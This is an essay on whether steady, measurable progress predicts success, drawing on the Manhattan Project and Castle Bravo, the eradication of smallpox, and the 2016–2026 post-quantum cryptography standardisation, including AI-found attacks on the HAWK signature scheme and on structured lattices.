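In 1940 no explosive was twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, according to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, part of a wider AI Impacts survey of jumps in technology, estimates that this increase would have taken about 7,000 years at the rate explosives had improved since gunpowder. The exact figure means little, because the earlier improvement was so slow that a small change to the trend line changes it by thousands of years. But other reasonable trend lines still give more than 3,000 years.

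Explosive power did not become cheaper at the same time. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 in 1920. An early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including a share of the whole project's cost. AI Impacts warns that the comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb.

The jump came from switching to fission, which releases energy by splitting the nucleus. This yields far more energy than chemical explosives, which only rearrange the bonds between atoms. No amount of work on chemical explosives would have closed the gap, so the jump could not have been predicted from their history. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes, however, that most physicists thought nuclear weapons plausible from about 1939, and suggests that the United States may have spent so much because the jump was already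 foreseeable.

### Counting neutrons

To build a bomb, physicists needed to know the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface. Until late 1944 nobody had enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, to measure the critical mass directly. Physicists had to calculate it from measurements on small samples. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) collects their estimates for a bare sphere.

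| Date | Who made the estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Britain | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD, a British government committee | 9 kg, or 43 kg at worst |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 kg |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| March 1943 | Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory | about 60 kg |
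| Today | | 46 kg |

Frisch and Peierls were wrong by a factor of almost 80, because they greatly overestimated how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235. Their memorandum still helped persuade the British government to set up the MAUD committee. Later estimates rose and fell, as did the mood at Los Alamos.

The data behind the estimates improved more steadily. Early errors often exceeded 25 to 50%, and by 1945 physicists had cut many of them to between 5 and 10%. Chadwick finds that the first Los Alamos estimates were close to the final ones partly by luck. Physicists had overestimated the chance of fission and underestimated the number of neutrons it releases, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

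The National Academy's committee called its conclusion that a bomb was possible "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be", even though its highest estimate of the critical mass was 50 times its lowest. The amount of uranium-235 a bomb would take was therefore very uncertain, and so was the time the factories would need to produce it.

Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had a much better progress measure when it built the first reactor, which started up in December 1942. Suppose each neutron leads, on average, to *k* neutrons in the next generation. Counting all generations, one neutron from outside then gives rise to

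*M* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

neutrons. If *k* is 0.9, *M* is 10, and if *k* is 0.99, *M* is 100. When *k* reaches 1, the reaction sustains itself. As the team added layers of uranium, it measured the neutrons in the middle of the pile and plotted 1/*M*, which equals 1 − *k* and falls to zero at the critical point. Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*, write that the plot clearly predicted which layer would start the reaction. Someone who plotted the number of neutrons instead would have seen it shoot up near the end. The same measurements can look like steady progress or like a jump, depending on what people plot.

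Starting in late 1944, Los Alamos physicists used the same method on uranium spheres of increasing size. Predictions from the small spheres varied widely, but became more accurate as the spheres got larger. They cancelled the last planned sphere, partly because the one before it had given good enough results.

### The trouble with plutonium

The American programme, the Manhattan Project, pursued several approaches at once. In December 1942 its leaders decided to build two kinds of plant for separating uranium-235 and a third for making plutonium, an element chemists had discovered only two years before. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled that they had expected at least one of the three methods to fail (Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*), but all three worked.

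Los Alamos had planned a plutonium bomb that used a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another, but the plan failed. The first samples, from Berkeley, were almost pure plutonium-239. Plutonium from a reactor also contains plutonium-240, which often splits without being hit by a neutron and releases neutrons when it does. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that these neutrons would start the reaction before the two pieces had come fully together, so the bomb would fizzle. Langley had made a similar mistake when he relied on his model aeroplanes, but the physicists discovered theirs before they had built a bomb.

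That summer Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it becomes critical. Explosives had until then been crude tools. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (Brown and Borovina, 2021) describes how the laboratory ran hundreds of experiments to make them precise. The laboratory could learn some properties only by trial, because an explosive behaved differently in the full arrangement than it did alone.

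Calculations also let the laboratory rule out designs without building them. *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) reports that simulations on punched-card machines showed the original hollow core might collapse unevenly. The laboratory switched to a solid core, which Robert Christy had proposed in September 1944. By April 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the bomb had gone "from doubtful to probable" in nine months.

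Outsiders could see none of this. A voluntary censorship code kept words such as "atomic" and "fission" out of the American press, so their absence from newspapers in 1944 did not indicate a lack of progress.

### Why only one design had a full trial

Oppenheimer had decided in February 1944 that implosion would need a nuclear test close to full scale. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum On Test Of Implosion Gadget* (1944), he explains why he could not begin with smaller tests, the way the Wrights began with short glides. A bomb reaches temperatures and pressures that no laboratory could produce. His colleagues had suggested using so little plutonium that the reaction would die out harmlessly, but to choose the amount they would have needed to know the radius of the squeezed core to within 5%. They also had reason to doubt that implosions would be consistent enough. Oppenheimer thought an explosion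 of several thousand tons would be much easier to predict than a negligible one.

The laboratory did make one full-scale test of the explosives without a plutonium core, just before the real trial. According to the National Park Service, the first results seemed to show that the bomb would fail. Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, went through the data overnight and concluded that they did not show this. On 16 July 1945 the plutonium bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert, in a test Oppenheimer had named Trinity. Groves reported that it was "successful beyond the most optimistic expectations" (*The Commanding General, Manhattan District Project (Groves) to the Secretary of War*).

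The gun-type uranium bomb was far simpler. Artillery engineers already knew how to fire one object into another, and uranium-235 releases few stray neutrons. Los Alamos tested every component separately, but these tests could not show whether a chain reaction would grow as fast as theory predicted.

Reactors depend on a small share of neutrons that emerge late, which keeps the reaction slow enough to control. A bomb has to run on the neutrons that emerge almost instantly, and by the end of 1944 nobody had produced such a chain reaction. Frisch proposed a way to create one for a few thousandths of a second. Early in 1945 his group built a tower about six metres high and dropped a slug of uranium compound through a hole in a larger, almost critical block of the same material. The reaction surged as the slug passed through and died away as it fell out.

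The physicist Richard Feynman compared the idea to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon, and the machine became known as the Dragon. In a talk reprinted in *Critical Assemblies* (Kimpland, Grove and colleagues, 2021), Frisch recalled that the bursts agreed very well with theory. Two members of the group, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, later died in accidents with other nearly critical assemblies.

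Carr (2020), in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, calls the Dragon experiments proof that the uranium bomb would work, and its success "a mathematical certainty". That is too strong, and Carr, a historian, wrote it with hindsight. In April 1945 Groves could predict only that the explosion would equal between 8,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT. Scarcity was another reason not to test the bomb, because a test would have used up the only one they had. OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, adds that the success of the more complicated plutonium bomb suggested the simpler uranium bomb would work too. That could only have reassured them later, because Groves was already planning in April to use the uranium bomb "without previous full scale test", and the plutonium bomb was not tested until Trinity in July.

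### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT, with a possible range of 4 to 8 million, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. The actual yield was 15 million. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, irradiating islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had more experience than the builders of the uranium bomb, since the United States had already exploded a hydrogen device in 1952. But that device used liquid fuel, and Castle Bravo was the first American test with solid fuel.

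The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the lithium in the new fuel. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers supposedly assumed that lithium-7, the more common form, would do nothing. But a fast enough neutron can break lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron, which can then make more tritium from lithium-6. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives this explanation as an example of a danger in nature that outstanding scientists failed to anticipate.

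The usual explanation is false, according to *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024). Modern calculations at Los Alamos show that lithium-7 added little to the explosion, and a separate check at Lawrence Livermore gave similar results, though the paper does not give the calculations in detail. Physicists did underestimate the lithium-7 reaction. A paper published on the day of the test put the chance of one form of it at about a seventh of the modern value for the whole reaction. But Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the true cause may never be known.

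If they are right, even Los Alamos's own internal documents repeated a wrong explanation for decades. The lithium story is easy to believe because the laboratory's estimate of the reaction rose more than sixfold within months of the test. It also makes the error seem to come from one missing fact, which a better list of reactions would have included. An error with no known cause is more troubling because nobody can tell which other calculations might contain it.

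Nielsen contrasts Castle Bravo with a 1946 calculation of whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Physicists correctly concluded that it could not. They could not have used trial and error, since a wrong answer would have ended almost all life on Earth.

Theory had been even less accurate at Trinity. In April 1945 Groves forecast 4,000 to 6,000 tons for the plutonium bomb, and *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) puts the actual figure at 24,800. The explosion was at least four times as large as he had forecast, compared with two and a half times at Bikini. The extra force only made Trinity a greater success, because the test was meant to find out whether the bomb would work at all. But people's safety at Bikini depended on the explosion not being much larger than the designers predicted, and the designers did not know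 enough to guarantee that.

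## The eradication of smallpox

Doctors had a working vaccine against smallpox in 1796, yet people kept catching the disease until 1977. The long delay lets us separate finding a solution from carrying it out across the world, two tasks that the steady-progress claim conflates. Health workers had an advantage over the designers of Castle Bravo, because a team that failed in one village could do better in the next.

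### From inoculation to vaccination

Smallpox killed 20 to 30% of the people who caught it and left most survivors scarred. Survivors never caught it again, and people who caught it through a scratch in the skin were usually less ill. Healers therefore began to deliberately infect healthy people with pus or scabs from patients, a practice called variolation. *Early Efforts at Control*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's official history of the eradication campaign, traces variolation in China to about the year 1000. Variolation killed only 0.5 to 2% of the people who underwent it, but they could pass on smallpox at full strength.

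Variolation reached Britain in 1721 and became common there after the Sutton family simplified it in the 1760s. It also happened to give country doctors a way to test who was immune. Edward Jenner, a doctor in Gloucestershire, found that it had no effect on some patients, who turned out to have had cowpox, a mild disease that people caught by milking infected cows. Dairy workers had a "vague opinion" that cowpox protected them, but older farmers told Jenner that nobody had thought so in their youth. He thought this was because doctors had rarely variolated working people before the Suttons.

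Others had tried cowpox before Jenner. The chapter lists six people who may have inoculated someone with it, the earliest in 1765. But Jenner tested whether it worked. On 14 May 1796 he took matter from a cowpox sore on the hand of a young woman, Sarah Nelmes, and put it into the arm of eight-year-old James Phipps. Six weeks later he exposed the boy to smallpox, and Phipps did not develop it, as DiMaio recounts in *Thank You, Edward. Merci, Louis* (2016). Jenner repeated the experiment on other children and published his results in 1798. *Edward Jenner's Inquiry; a bicentenary analysis* (1999) calls his experimental evidence slender, but other doctors soon supplied more. By 1803 doctors in Germany had vaccinated 17,000 people and later inoculated more than 8,000 of them with smallpox to check that they were immune.

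It is debatable whether steady progress led to vaccination. Progress in variolation could be measured by death rates. In the 1720s James Jurin of the Royal Society collected doctors' results and found that one in six smallpox patients died, compared with one in 48 to one in 60 of the people they variolated. But variolation gave people smallpox, so it would have spread the disease even if it had been perfectly safe for the recipient. Vaccination came from switching to a different virus, cowpox, much as the atomic bomb came from switching to fission. Jenner had studied cowpox for about 20 years by then. When he learned that some people who had apparently had cowpox still caught smallpox, he concluded that the name covered several diseases, only one of which gave protection. He advanced by steps, but before 1796 nothing showed how close he or anyone else was to a safe vaccine.

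### Why a working vaccine was not enough

In 1801 Jenner predicted that vaccination would lead to the "annihilation" of smallpox. He was right, but it took another 176 years.

The first difficulty was supply. Cowpox was rare, so doctors kept the vaccine going by passing it from one person's arm to the next. In 1803, a Spanish expedition set out across the Atlantic with 20 orphans, who were vaccinated in succession so that the vaccine would be fresh on arrival. Arm-to-arm vaccination could also spread other diseases. In Rivalta, Italy, in 1861, vaccine from a child with undiagnosed syphilis infected 44 of 63 children. Producers in Naples had already begun growing vaccine on calves, but Britain did not ban public vaccinators from using the arm-to-arm method until 1898.

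Jenner also believed, wrongly, that one vaccination protected people for life. In Sweden, vaccination cut smallpox deaths more than a hundredfold by the early 1820s, but epidemics later returned on a smaller scale, and more of the victims were adults. Germany made a second vaccination compulsory in 1874. By 1890 smallpox killed about one person per million in Prussia and 249 per million in Austria, which vaccinated people only once. Elsewhere, many people resisted compulsory vaccination, especially in Britain.

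Richer countries eliminated smallpox in the first half of the 20th century, but in hot countries the liquid vaccine spoiled quickly. According to the Center for Global Development, worldwide eradication became practical only in the early 1950s, when manufacturers could produce large quantities of a reliable vaccine that did not need cold storage. So for most of the 170-odd years, the world lacked a heat-stable vaccine as well as the organisation to deliver it.

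### The programme of 1967

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted eradication as a goal in 1959 but made limited progress until its member states voted more money for an intensified programme, which began in January 1967. Many people doubted the programme would work. Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, repeats a story that WHO's director-general wanted an American in charge so that the United States would get the blame when it failed. The job went to the epidemiologist Donald Henderson, who later co-wrote the official history.

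The programme relied on freeze-dried vaccine, a powder that withstood heat. When WHO first tested samples from producers, fewer than 10% were acceptable. WHO wrote manuals and sent advisers to laboratories, and the share of batches that met its standard rose to 31% in 1967, 76% in 1972 and 96% in 1976. Vaccinators also got the bifurcated needle, which held a drop of vaccine between two prongs and used much less vaccine than earlier methods. According to *Smallpox Eradication*, almost anyone could learn to use it in a few minutes, and more than 95% of vaccinations with it succeeded.

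WHO planned to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every country. A simple calculation makes this look sensible. If one patient infects *R* others when nobody is immune, each case leads to less than one more, on average, once the immune share of the population exceeds

1 − 1/*R*

For smallpox, Cohen gives an *R* of about 3.5 to 6, so between 71 and 83% of people need to be immune. But this assumes that immune people are spread evenly through the population, which they were not. In Central Java, surveyors found in 1969 that more than 95% of 23 million people had been vaccinated, yet the province recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the unvaccinated. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980* states that planners had chosen the 80% target because they thought it achievable.

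The number of vaccinations was therefore a misleading measure. Vaccinators could raise it by repeatedly vaccinating the same schoolchildren, while smallpox kept spreading among people who were hard to reach.

### Vaccinating around each case

The alternative was to look for patients and vaccinate the people around them. People with smallpox became infectious only once they had a rash, and they usually infected only people in close contact with them. Each new round of cases took 10 to 14 days to appear, which gave teams time to act.

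A shortage in eastern Nigeria showed how well this could work. In December 1966 the American epidemiologist William Foege and his colleagues were waiting for vehicles and supplies when a missionary told them about smallpox in a village. According to Lane, the first shipments of vaccine had not arrived, so Foege proposed using the little they had to vaccinate patients' close contacts. *Western and Central Africa*, another chapter of the official history, reports that they stopped this outbreak of 19 cases in four weeks and two smaller ones in three. Missionaries with a radio network helped them look for more cases, but they found none nearby. By the end of June 1967 smallpox seemed to have disappeared from the whole region, although the programme had vaccinated only 750,000 of its 12 million people.

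This was not a clean test, because the team had also vaccinated whole populations in and around two towns, and civil war halted the work almost immediately, before anyone could check further. But researchers in Pakistan had independently found that smallpox spread slowly and in clusters. The idea dated back at least to the 1870s, when the English city of Leicester, where many people opposed vaccination, began isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. WHO's plan for 1967 also included tracing cases and containing outbreaks, but its staff had expected this to matter most near the end of each campaign. After the work in Nigeria, some of them wanted to start with it.

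Most of the western and central African countries in the programme adopted this approach in 1968. Reported cases rose from 197 in August to 289 in September, because teams were finding previously unreported patients, and then fell steadily. The region had its last case in May 1970. Mass vaccination continued throughout and had already reduced the number of cases, so it is impossible to tell from the African figures how much of the success was due to containment.

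India was slower to change. The measures that had worked in Africa proved too weak in India's crowded northern plains, where smallpox spread before teams heard of cases. In the autumn of 1973, India's health workers began week-long searches for cases, village by village.

### What the case reports measured

Case reports gave the programme feedback as well as a measure of progress. Teams used them to decide where to go next, and learned from further cases that containment had failed. Henderson thought that a prompt visit from a team did more to encourage reporting than any number of government orders, because it showed local staff that someone read their reports.

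The country counts below and the case totals up to 1973 come from *A Chronology of Progress, 1967-1980*. The later case totals come from Statista's *Reported number of smallpox cases globally between 1920 and 1980*. Each year's count includes every country within which smallpox was spreading at any time that year, including countries the disease had re-entered.

| Year | Countries with endemic smallpox | Reported cases worldwide |
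|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 31 | 131,776 |
| 1968 | 31 | 79,951 |
| 1969 | 23 | 54,199 |
| 1970 | 18 | 33,693 |
| 1971 | 14 | 52,807 |
| 1972 | 11 | 65,140 |
| 1973 | 6 | 135,904 |
| 1974 | 5 | 218,367 |
| 1975 | 4 | 19,278 |
| 1976 | 2 | 954 |
| 1977 | 1 | 3,234 |

The number of countries with smallpox fell almost continuously, but reported cases rose more than sixfold between 1970 and 1974. Anyone following only the case counts in 1974 would have thought the programme was failing, though it succeeded three years later.

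Some of the rise in reported cases was real. Refugees carried smallpox back into Bangladesh in 1972, and India found nearly 50,000 cases in May 1974 alone. But some came from better reporting. In 1967 officials thought they learned of about one case in 20, but field experience soon suggested one in 100, which would mean about 13 million cases that year. In Ethiopia, reported cases jumped from 722 in 1970 to 26,329 in 1971 because a programme with fewer than 80 staff had started searching for cases.

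Falling case counts could also mislead officials. India's reported cases fell from 84,902 in 1967 to 12,773 in 1970, and its government was confident that it was winning, but part of the fall came from changes to the notification system that discouraged reporting. The searches of autumn 1973 found more than 30,000 cases in three months, more than India had reported in any of the previous four years. The governments of Iran and Iraq hid cases in the early 1970s, and an outbreak in Yugoslavia in 1972 came from Iraq. In 1976 the world went seven weeks without a reported case before Somalia announced a few, and WHO later learned that the authorities there had known of many more.

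By mid-1974 the programme in Asia had a better measure, the number of villages or town districts with a case in the past four weeks. That number fell from 8,086 in June to 517 at the end of the year. It also gave early warning of the outbreak in Bangladesh, where floods and famine had displaced hundreds of thousands of people. The count there rose from 78 in October 1974 to 1,280 the following May. Extra money and staff helped end the outbreak by October 1975. Henderson later wrote that many national programmes had "hung by a thread", and that the whole effort might have failed if it had begun a year earlier or later.

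The last person to catch smallpox naturally developed a rash on 26 October 1977 in Merka, Somalia, according to CDC's *Smallpox Surveillance* (1978). The programme missed its ten-year target by less than ten months. Because a lack of reports might only mean that nobody was looking, WHO required two more years of searching and offered $1,000 for any confirmed case. Investigators followed up about 50 rumours a year, most of which were chickenpox. WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

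### The malaria programme

WHO had tried to eradicate malaria in much the same way. From 1955 its programme sent teams to spray the insides of houses with the insecticide DDT to kill the mosquitoes that carry the disease, and gave people drugs against the parasite. The early results were excellent. In Brazil cases fell from 6 million to 37,000, according to *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy*, and *The Global Health System* reports considerable success in 25 countries. But the programme left out much of sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria killed the most people, and progress elsewhere stalled. WHO gave up on eradication in 1969 and returned to controlling the disease.

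Part of the trouble was that mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, and the parasites became resistant to chloroquine, one of the main drugs. Donors also grew tired of paying. Countries without good health services could not sustain their gains, and malaria returned to many areas. A person vaccinated against smallpox stayed protected for years, whereas teams had to spray houses repeatedly to keep mosquitoes out.

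The malaria programme was also bad at learning from its failures. Henderson said its planners designed it like a military operation, to run identically everywhere. *A Research Agenda for Malaria Eradication* notes that they made no provision to evaluate or update the design, despite its obvious limitations. They did measure how common malaria was, but this was of limited use as feedback without a way to change the plan.

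Smallpox was a much easier target than malaria, so its managers' greater flexibility may not explain why it was eradicated. It had no animal host, nearly everyone who caught it had an obvious rash, and one dose of vaccine gave lasting protection. Many people carry malaria without symptoms, and one case can lead to far more new cases than one case of smallpox could. More flexible managers might have failed against malaria too. Either way, the malaria programme is strong evidence against the "sufficient" version of the steady-progress claim, because years of rapid, measurable gains ended well short of eradication.

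### What needed a steady process

These two programmes support the narrower claim that carrying out a solution worldwide takes a steady process, even if finding it did not. No single success could have ended smallpox, because any country that still had the disease could reinfect others. Health workers had to clear dozens of countries and keep them clear, which required repeated attempts, feedback and lasting gains.

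This is partly a matter of definition, since nobody can do a job in 31 countries all at once. Finding a solution is also hard to separate from delivering it. Freeze-dried vaccine was a discovery that made delivery possible, and health workers discovered the value of containment while delivering the vaccine.

Even so, the distinction helps in judging unsolved problems. In 1790, people had no good way of telling whether a safe vaccine was six years away or sixty. By 1960, an observer could have checked which countries had smallpox, how much of their vaccine worked and whether anyone was tracing cases, and predicted with some confidence that the disease would not disappear within a year or two. When a solution exists but must be delivered in many countries, a lack of visible progress is good evidence that the problem will last for some time.

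## Replacing cryptography before quantum computers can break it

Cryptographers have spent the past decade preparing for a quantum computer large enough to break the codes behind much of the internet's security. Nobody has built one. People often apply the steady-progress claim to risks like this, which someone has to deal with before they arrive. Smallpox, by contrast, was already killing people when doctors set out to stop it, and health workers could learn from each new case where they had failed.

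### What a quantum computer could do

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line, and it lets anyone check a digital signature. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, relies on two large primes being easy for computers to multiply but hard to recover from the product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could recover them quickly.

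Shor turned factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, dividing the powers of 7 (7, 49, 343, 2,401 and so on) by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length *r* = 4. 7^(*r*/2) is 49, and its neighbours are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so 15 = 3 × 5. RSA commonly uses 617-digit numbers, whose patterns are far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find their length efficiently. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key family.

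The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says nobody knows how long it will take to build such a machine, and that introducing new codes across the technology sector could take 10 to 20 years, according to Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*. Attackers can also record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the switch to new codes takes *y* years and the machine is *z* years away, the data is at risk when

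*x* + *y* > *z*

If medical records must stay private for 20 years and switching to new encryption takes 15, the switch would have to start 35 years before a quantum computer can break the old encryption. That computer may also be getting closer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a paper from 23 November 2026 that used AI to make a quantum attack on RSA more efficient.

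### A contest in which everyone attacks everyone else

NIST began its search for replacements in 2016. It invited cryptographers around the world to submit designs, and published them so that anyone could try to break them. Of the 82 submissions, 69 met the entry requirements. NIST kept 26 for a second round in 2019 and 15 for a third in 2020, judging speed and key size as well as security. In 2022 it chose four to become standards and kept four others for further study.

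NIST published the first three finished standards in August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. ML-KEM sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures.

Schneier (2024) pointed out in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that most of the proposed standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. In two dimensions anyone can see which points lie closest together, but in several hundred dimensions nobody knows a quick way to find them, even with a quantum computer. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. Dustin Moody, who leads the project, said it was essential to have a fallback in case ML-KEM turned out to be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *NIST selects HQC as backup algorithm for post-quantum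 encryption* (2025).

Nobody can test the new cryptographic designs against the kind of quantum computer they have to resist, so cryptographers work out attacks on paper. They can design a quantum algorithm and count the steps it would take without running it, as Shor did long before anyone had a useful quantum computer. The designs also have to withstand ordinary computers, and other researchers can sometimes break one completely with a laptop.

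In February 2022 Ward Beullens published an attack on Rainbow, a signature scheme that was a finalist in the third round of NIST's selection process. For one of Rainbow's proposed key sizes, the attack recovered the secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. In July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, less than a month after NIST had picked it for further study. Their attack took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

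Both designs failed before many people relied on them. The contest therefore had all three parts of a mechanism of progress: many designs, attacks that eliminated weak ones, and standards that preserved the survivors.

Cryptographers scrutinise claimed attacks as well as designs. In the summer of 2026, Daniel R. Simon, a quantum-computing researcher at Amazon Web Services, posted a draft argument that would have undermined the lattice standards. About two weeks later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that the argument could not lead to an efficient attack, as the security company Keyfactor reports.

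### An attack found in 60 hours

NIST asked for additional signature schemes in 2022. One of them was HAWK, whose designers included Leo Ducas, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). By July 2026 HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, supervised by a researcher who was not an expert in lattices, then found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

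HAWK relies on the difficulty of telling whether two differently described lattices are the same. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one. One copy of Claude dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another later found such a symmetry.

Anthropic says the attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. For the two larger versions, The Hacker News (2026) reports Anthropic's estimates that it fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Attacks on these larger versions are still impractical, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its original strength, and small keys were much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the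 next day. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a second team had independently attacked HAWK by a different route, using the AI model GPT-5.6.

The contest succeeded in HAWK's case, because HAWK failed before any deployed system used it. The failure also shows how much the contest's feedback depends on who is attacking. Two years of review had shown only that HAWK could resist the people who had tried to break it, and a much stronger attacker joined them in 2026.

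Checking an attack may now take longer than finding it. Claude spent a week developing an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once both sides share a key. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered a key.

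### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices, based on work by an internal Claude model. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shared the results with members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the group as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day of the release.

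The main result concerns structured lattices, which both ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. These lattices follow an algebraic pattern that makes the codes more efficient. The designers of Kyber, which became ML-KEM, had written that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice", so they estimated Kyber's security as if the structure were absent. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted this passage in June and argued that the reasoning covered only part of what an attacker might target. It also pointed out that the theorem connecting Kyber to its underlying lattice problem is "non-tight", so Kyber could be easier to break than the problem is to solve.

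Five months later, the new quantum algorithm did exploit the structure. Lattices of this kind consist of blocks of size *n*. If the number of blocks stays the same, the algorithm takes roughly

*n*^(*C* log₂ *n*) = 2^(*C* (log₂ *n*)²)

steps, where *C* is a constant. The best earlier attacks take something like 2^(*cn*) steps, with a different constant *c*. When *n* doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, the exponent for the earlier attacks doubles, but the exponent for the new one rises only from 100*C* to 121*C*. The new algorithm must therefore win once the blocks are large enough.

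The blocks in ML-KEM and ML-DSA are far too small for that. Their size is always 256, and the stronger versions have more blocks instead of larger ones. The panel estimated that, even for the weakest versions, the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already impractical. One reviewer still called the result a surprise "as a theoretical matter", according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

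The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, but it doesn't know whether these improvements will threaten codes of the size people use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, recommends reassessing how strong the standards' keys are, but advises people who already use them to do nothing for now. The panel also advises organisations to continue switching, since a quantum computer could break the old codes with far fewer resources than the new attack requires.

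Anthropic also found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthened the theory behind them. The panel regarded this as meaningful evidence that codes based on unstructured lattices are secure. It asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Such reports would make a system's survival much more informative, because ten years without a published attack could mean that skilled opponents worked hard and failed or that hardly anyone tried.

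On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its new standards. It urged organisations to speed up the switch and said that it and cryptographers urgently needed to reconsider how long the old codes would last. It promised a faster timetable for retiring them but gave no dates.

The old codes had become a more pressing concern the day before, on 2 December, when US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) distinguishes these discoveries from the published lattice papers and notes that the government has not named the affected codes. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that the discoveries came from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google and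 Mozilla announced the day after the agencies' announcement that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic-curve system. Outsiders therefore lack some of the most important evidence for judging how safe today's codes are.

### Surviving attacks is weak evidence of distance from failure

The MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that cryptography can become more trustworthy only if people with the most powerful tools try to break it. Proofs help too, but they usually show only that a code is safe if some mathematical problem is hard, and cryptographers believe the problem is hard mainly because nobody has solved it.

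Surviving these attempts doesn't measure how far a code is from failure. The cost of the best known attack is only an upper limit:

cost of the best possible attack ≤ cost of the best known attack

While researchers look for attacks and find none, their confidence grows and the right-hand side stays the same, but a new idea can make it collapse. The core of SIKE dated from 2011, and the attack that Castryck and Decru used to break it depended on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997.

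| Design | Year of the design or its direct forerunner | Later attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic McEliece | 1978 | 2026: a faster way to tell its public keys from random data | No immediate effect on its security |
| Rainbow | 2005 | 2022: key recovery in a weekend on a laptop | Out of the contest |
| SIKE | 2011 | 2022: key recovery in an hour on a laptop | Out of the contest |
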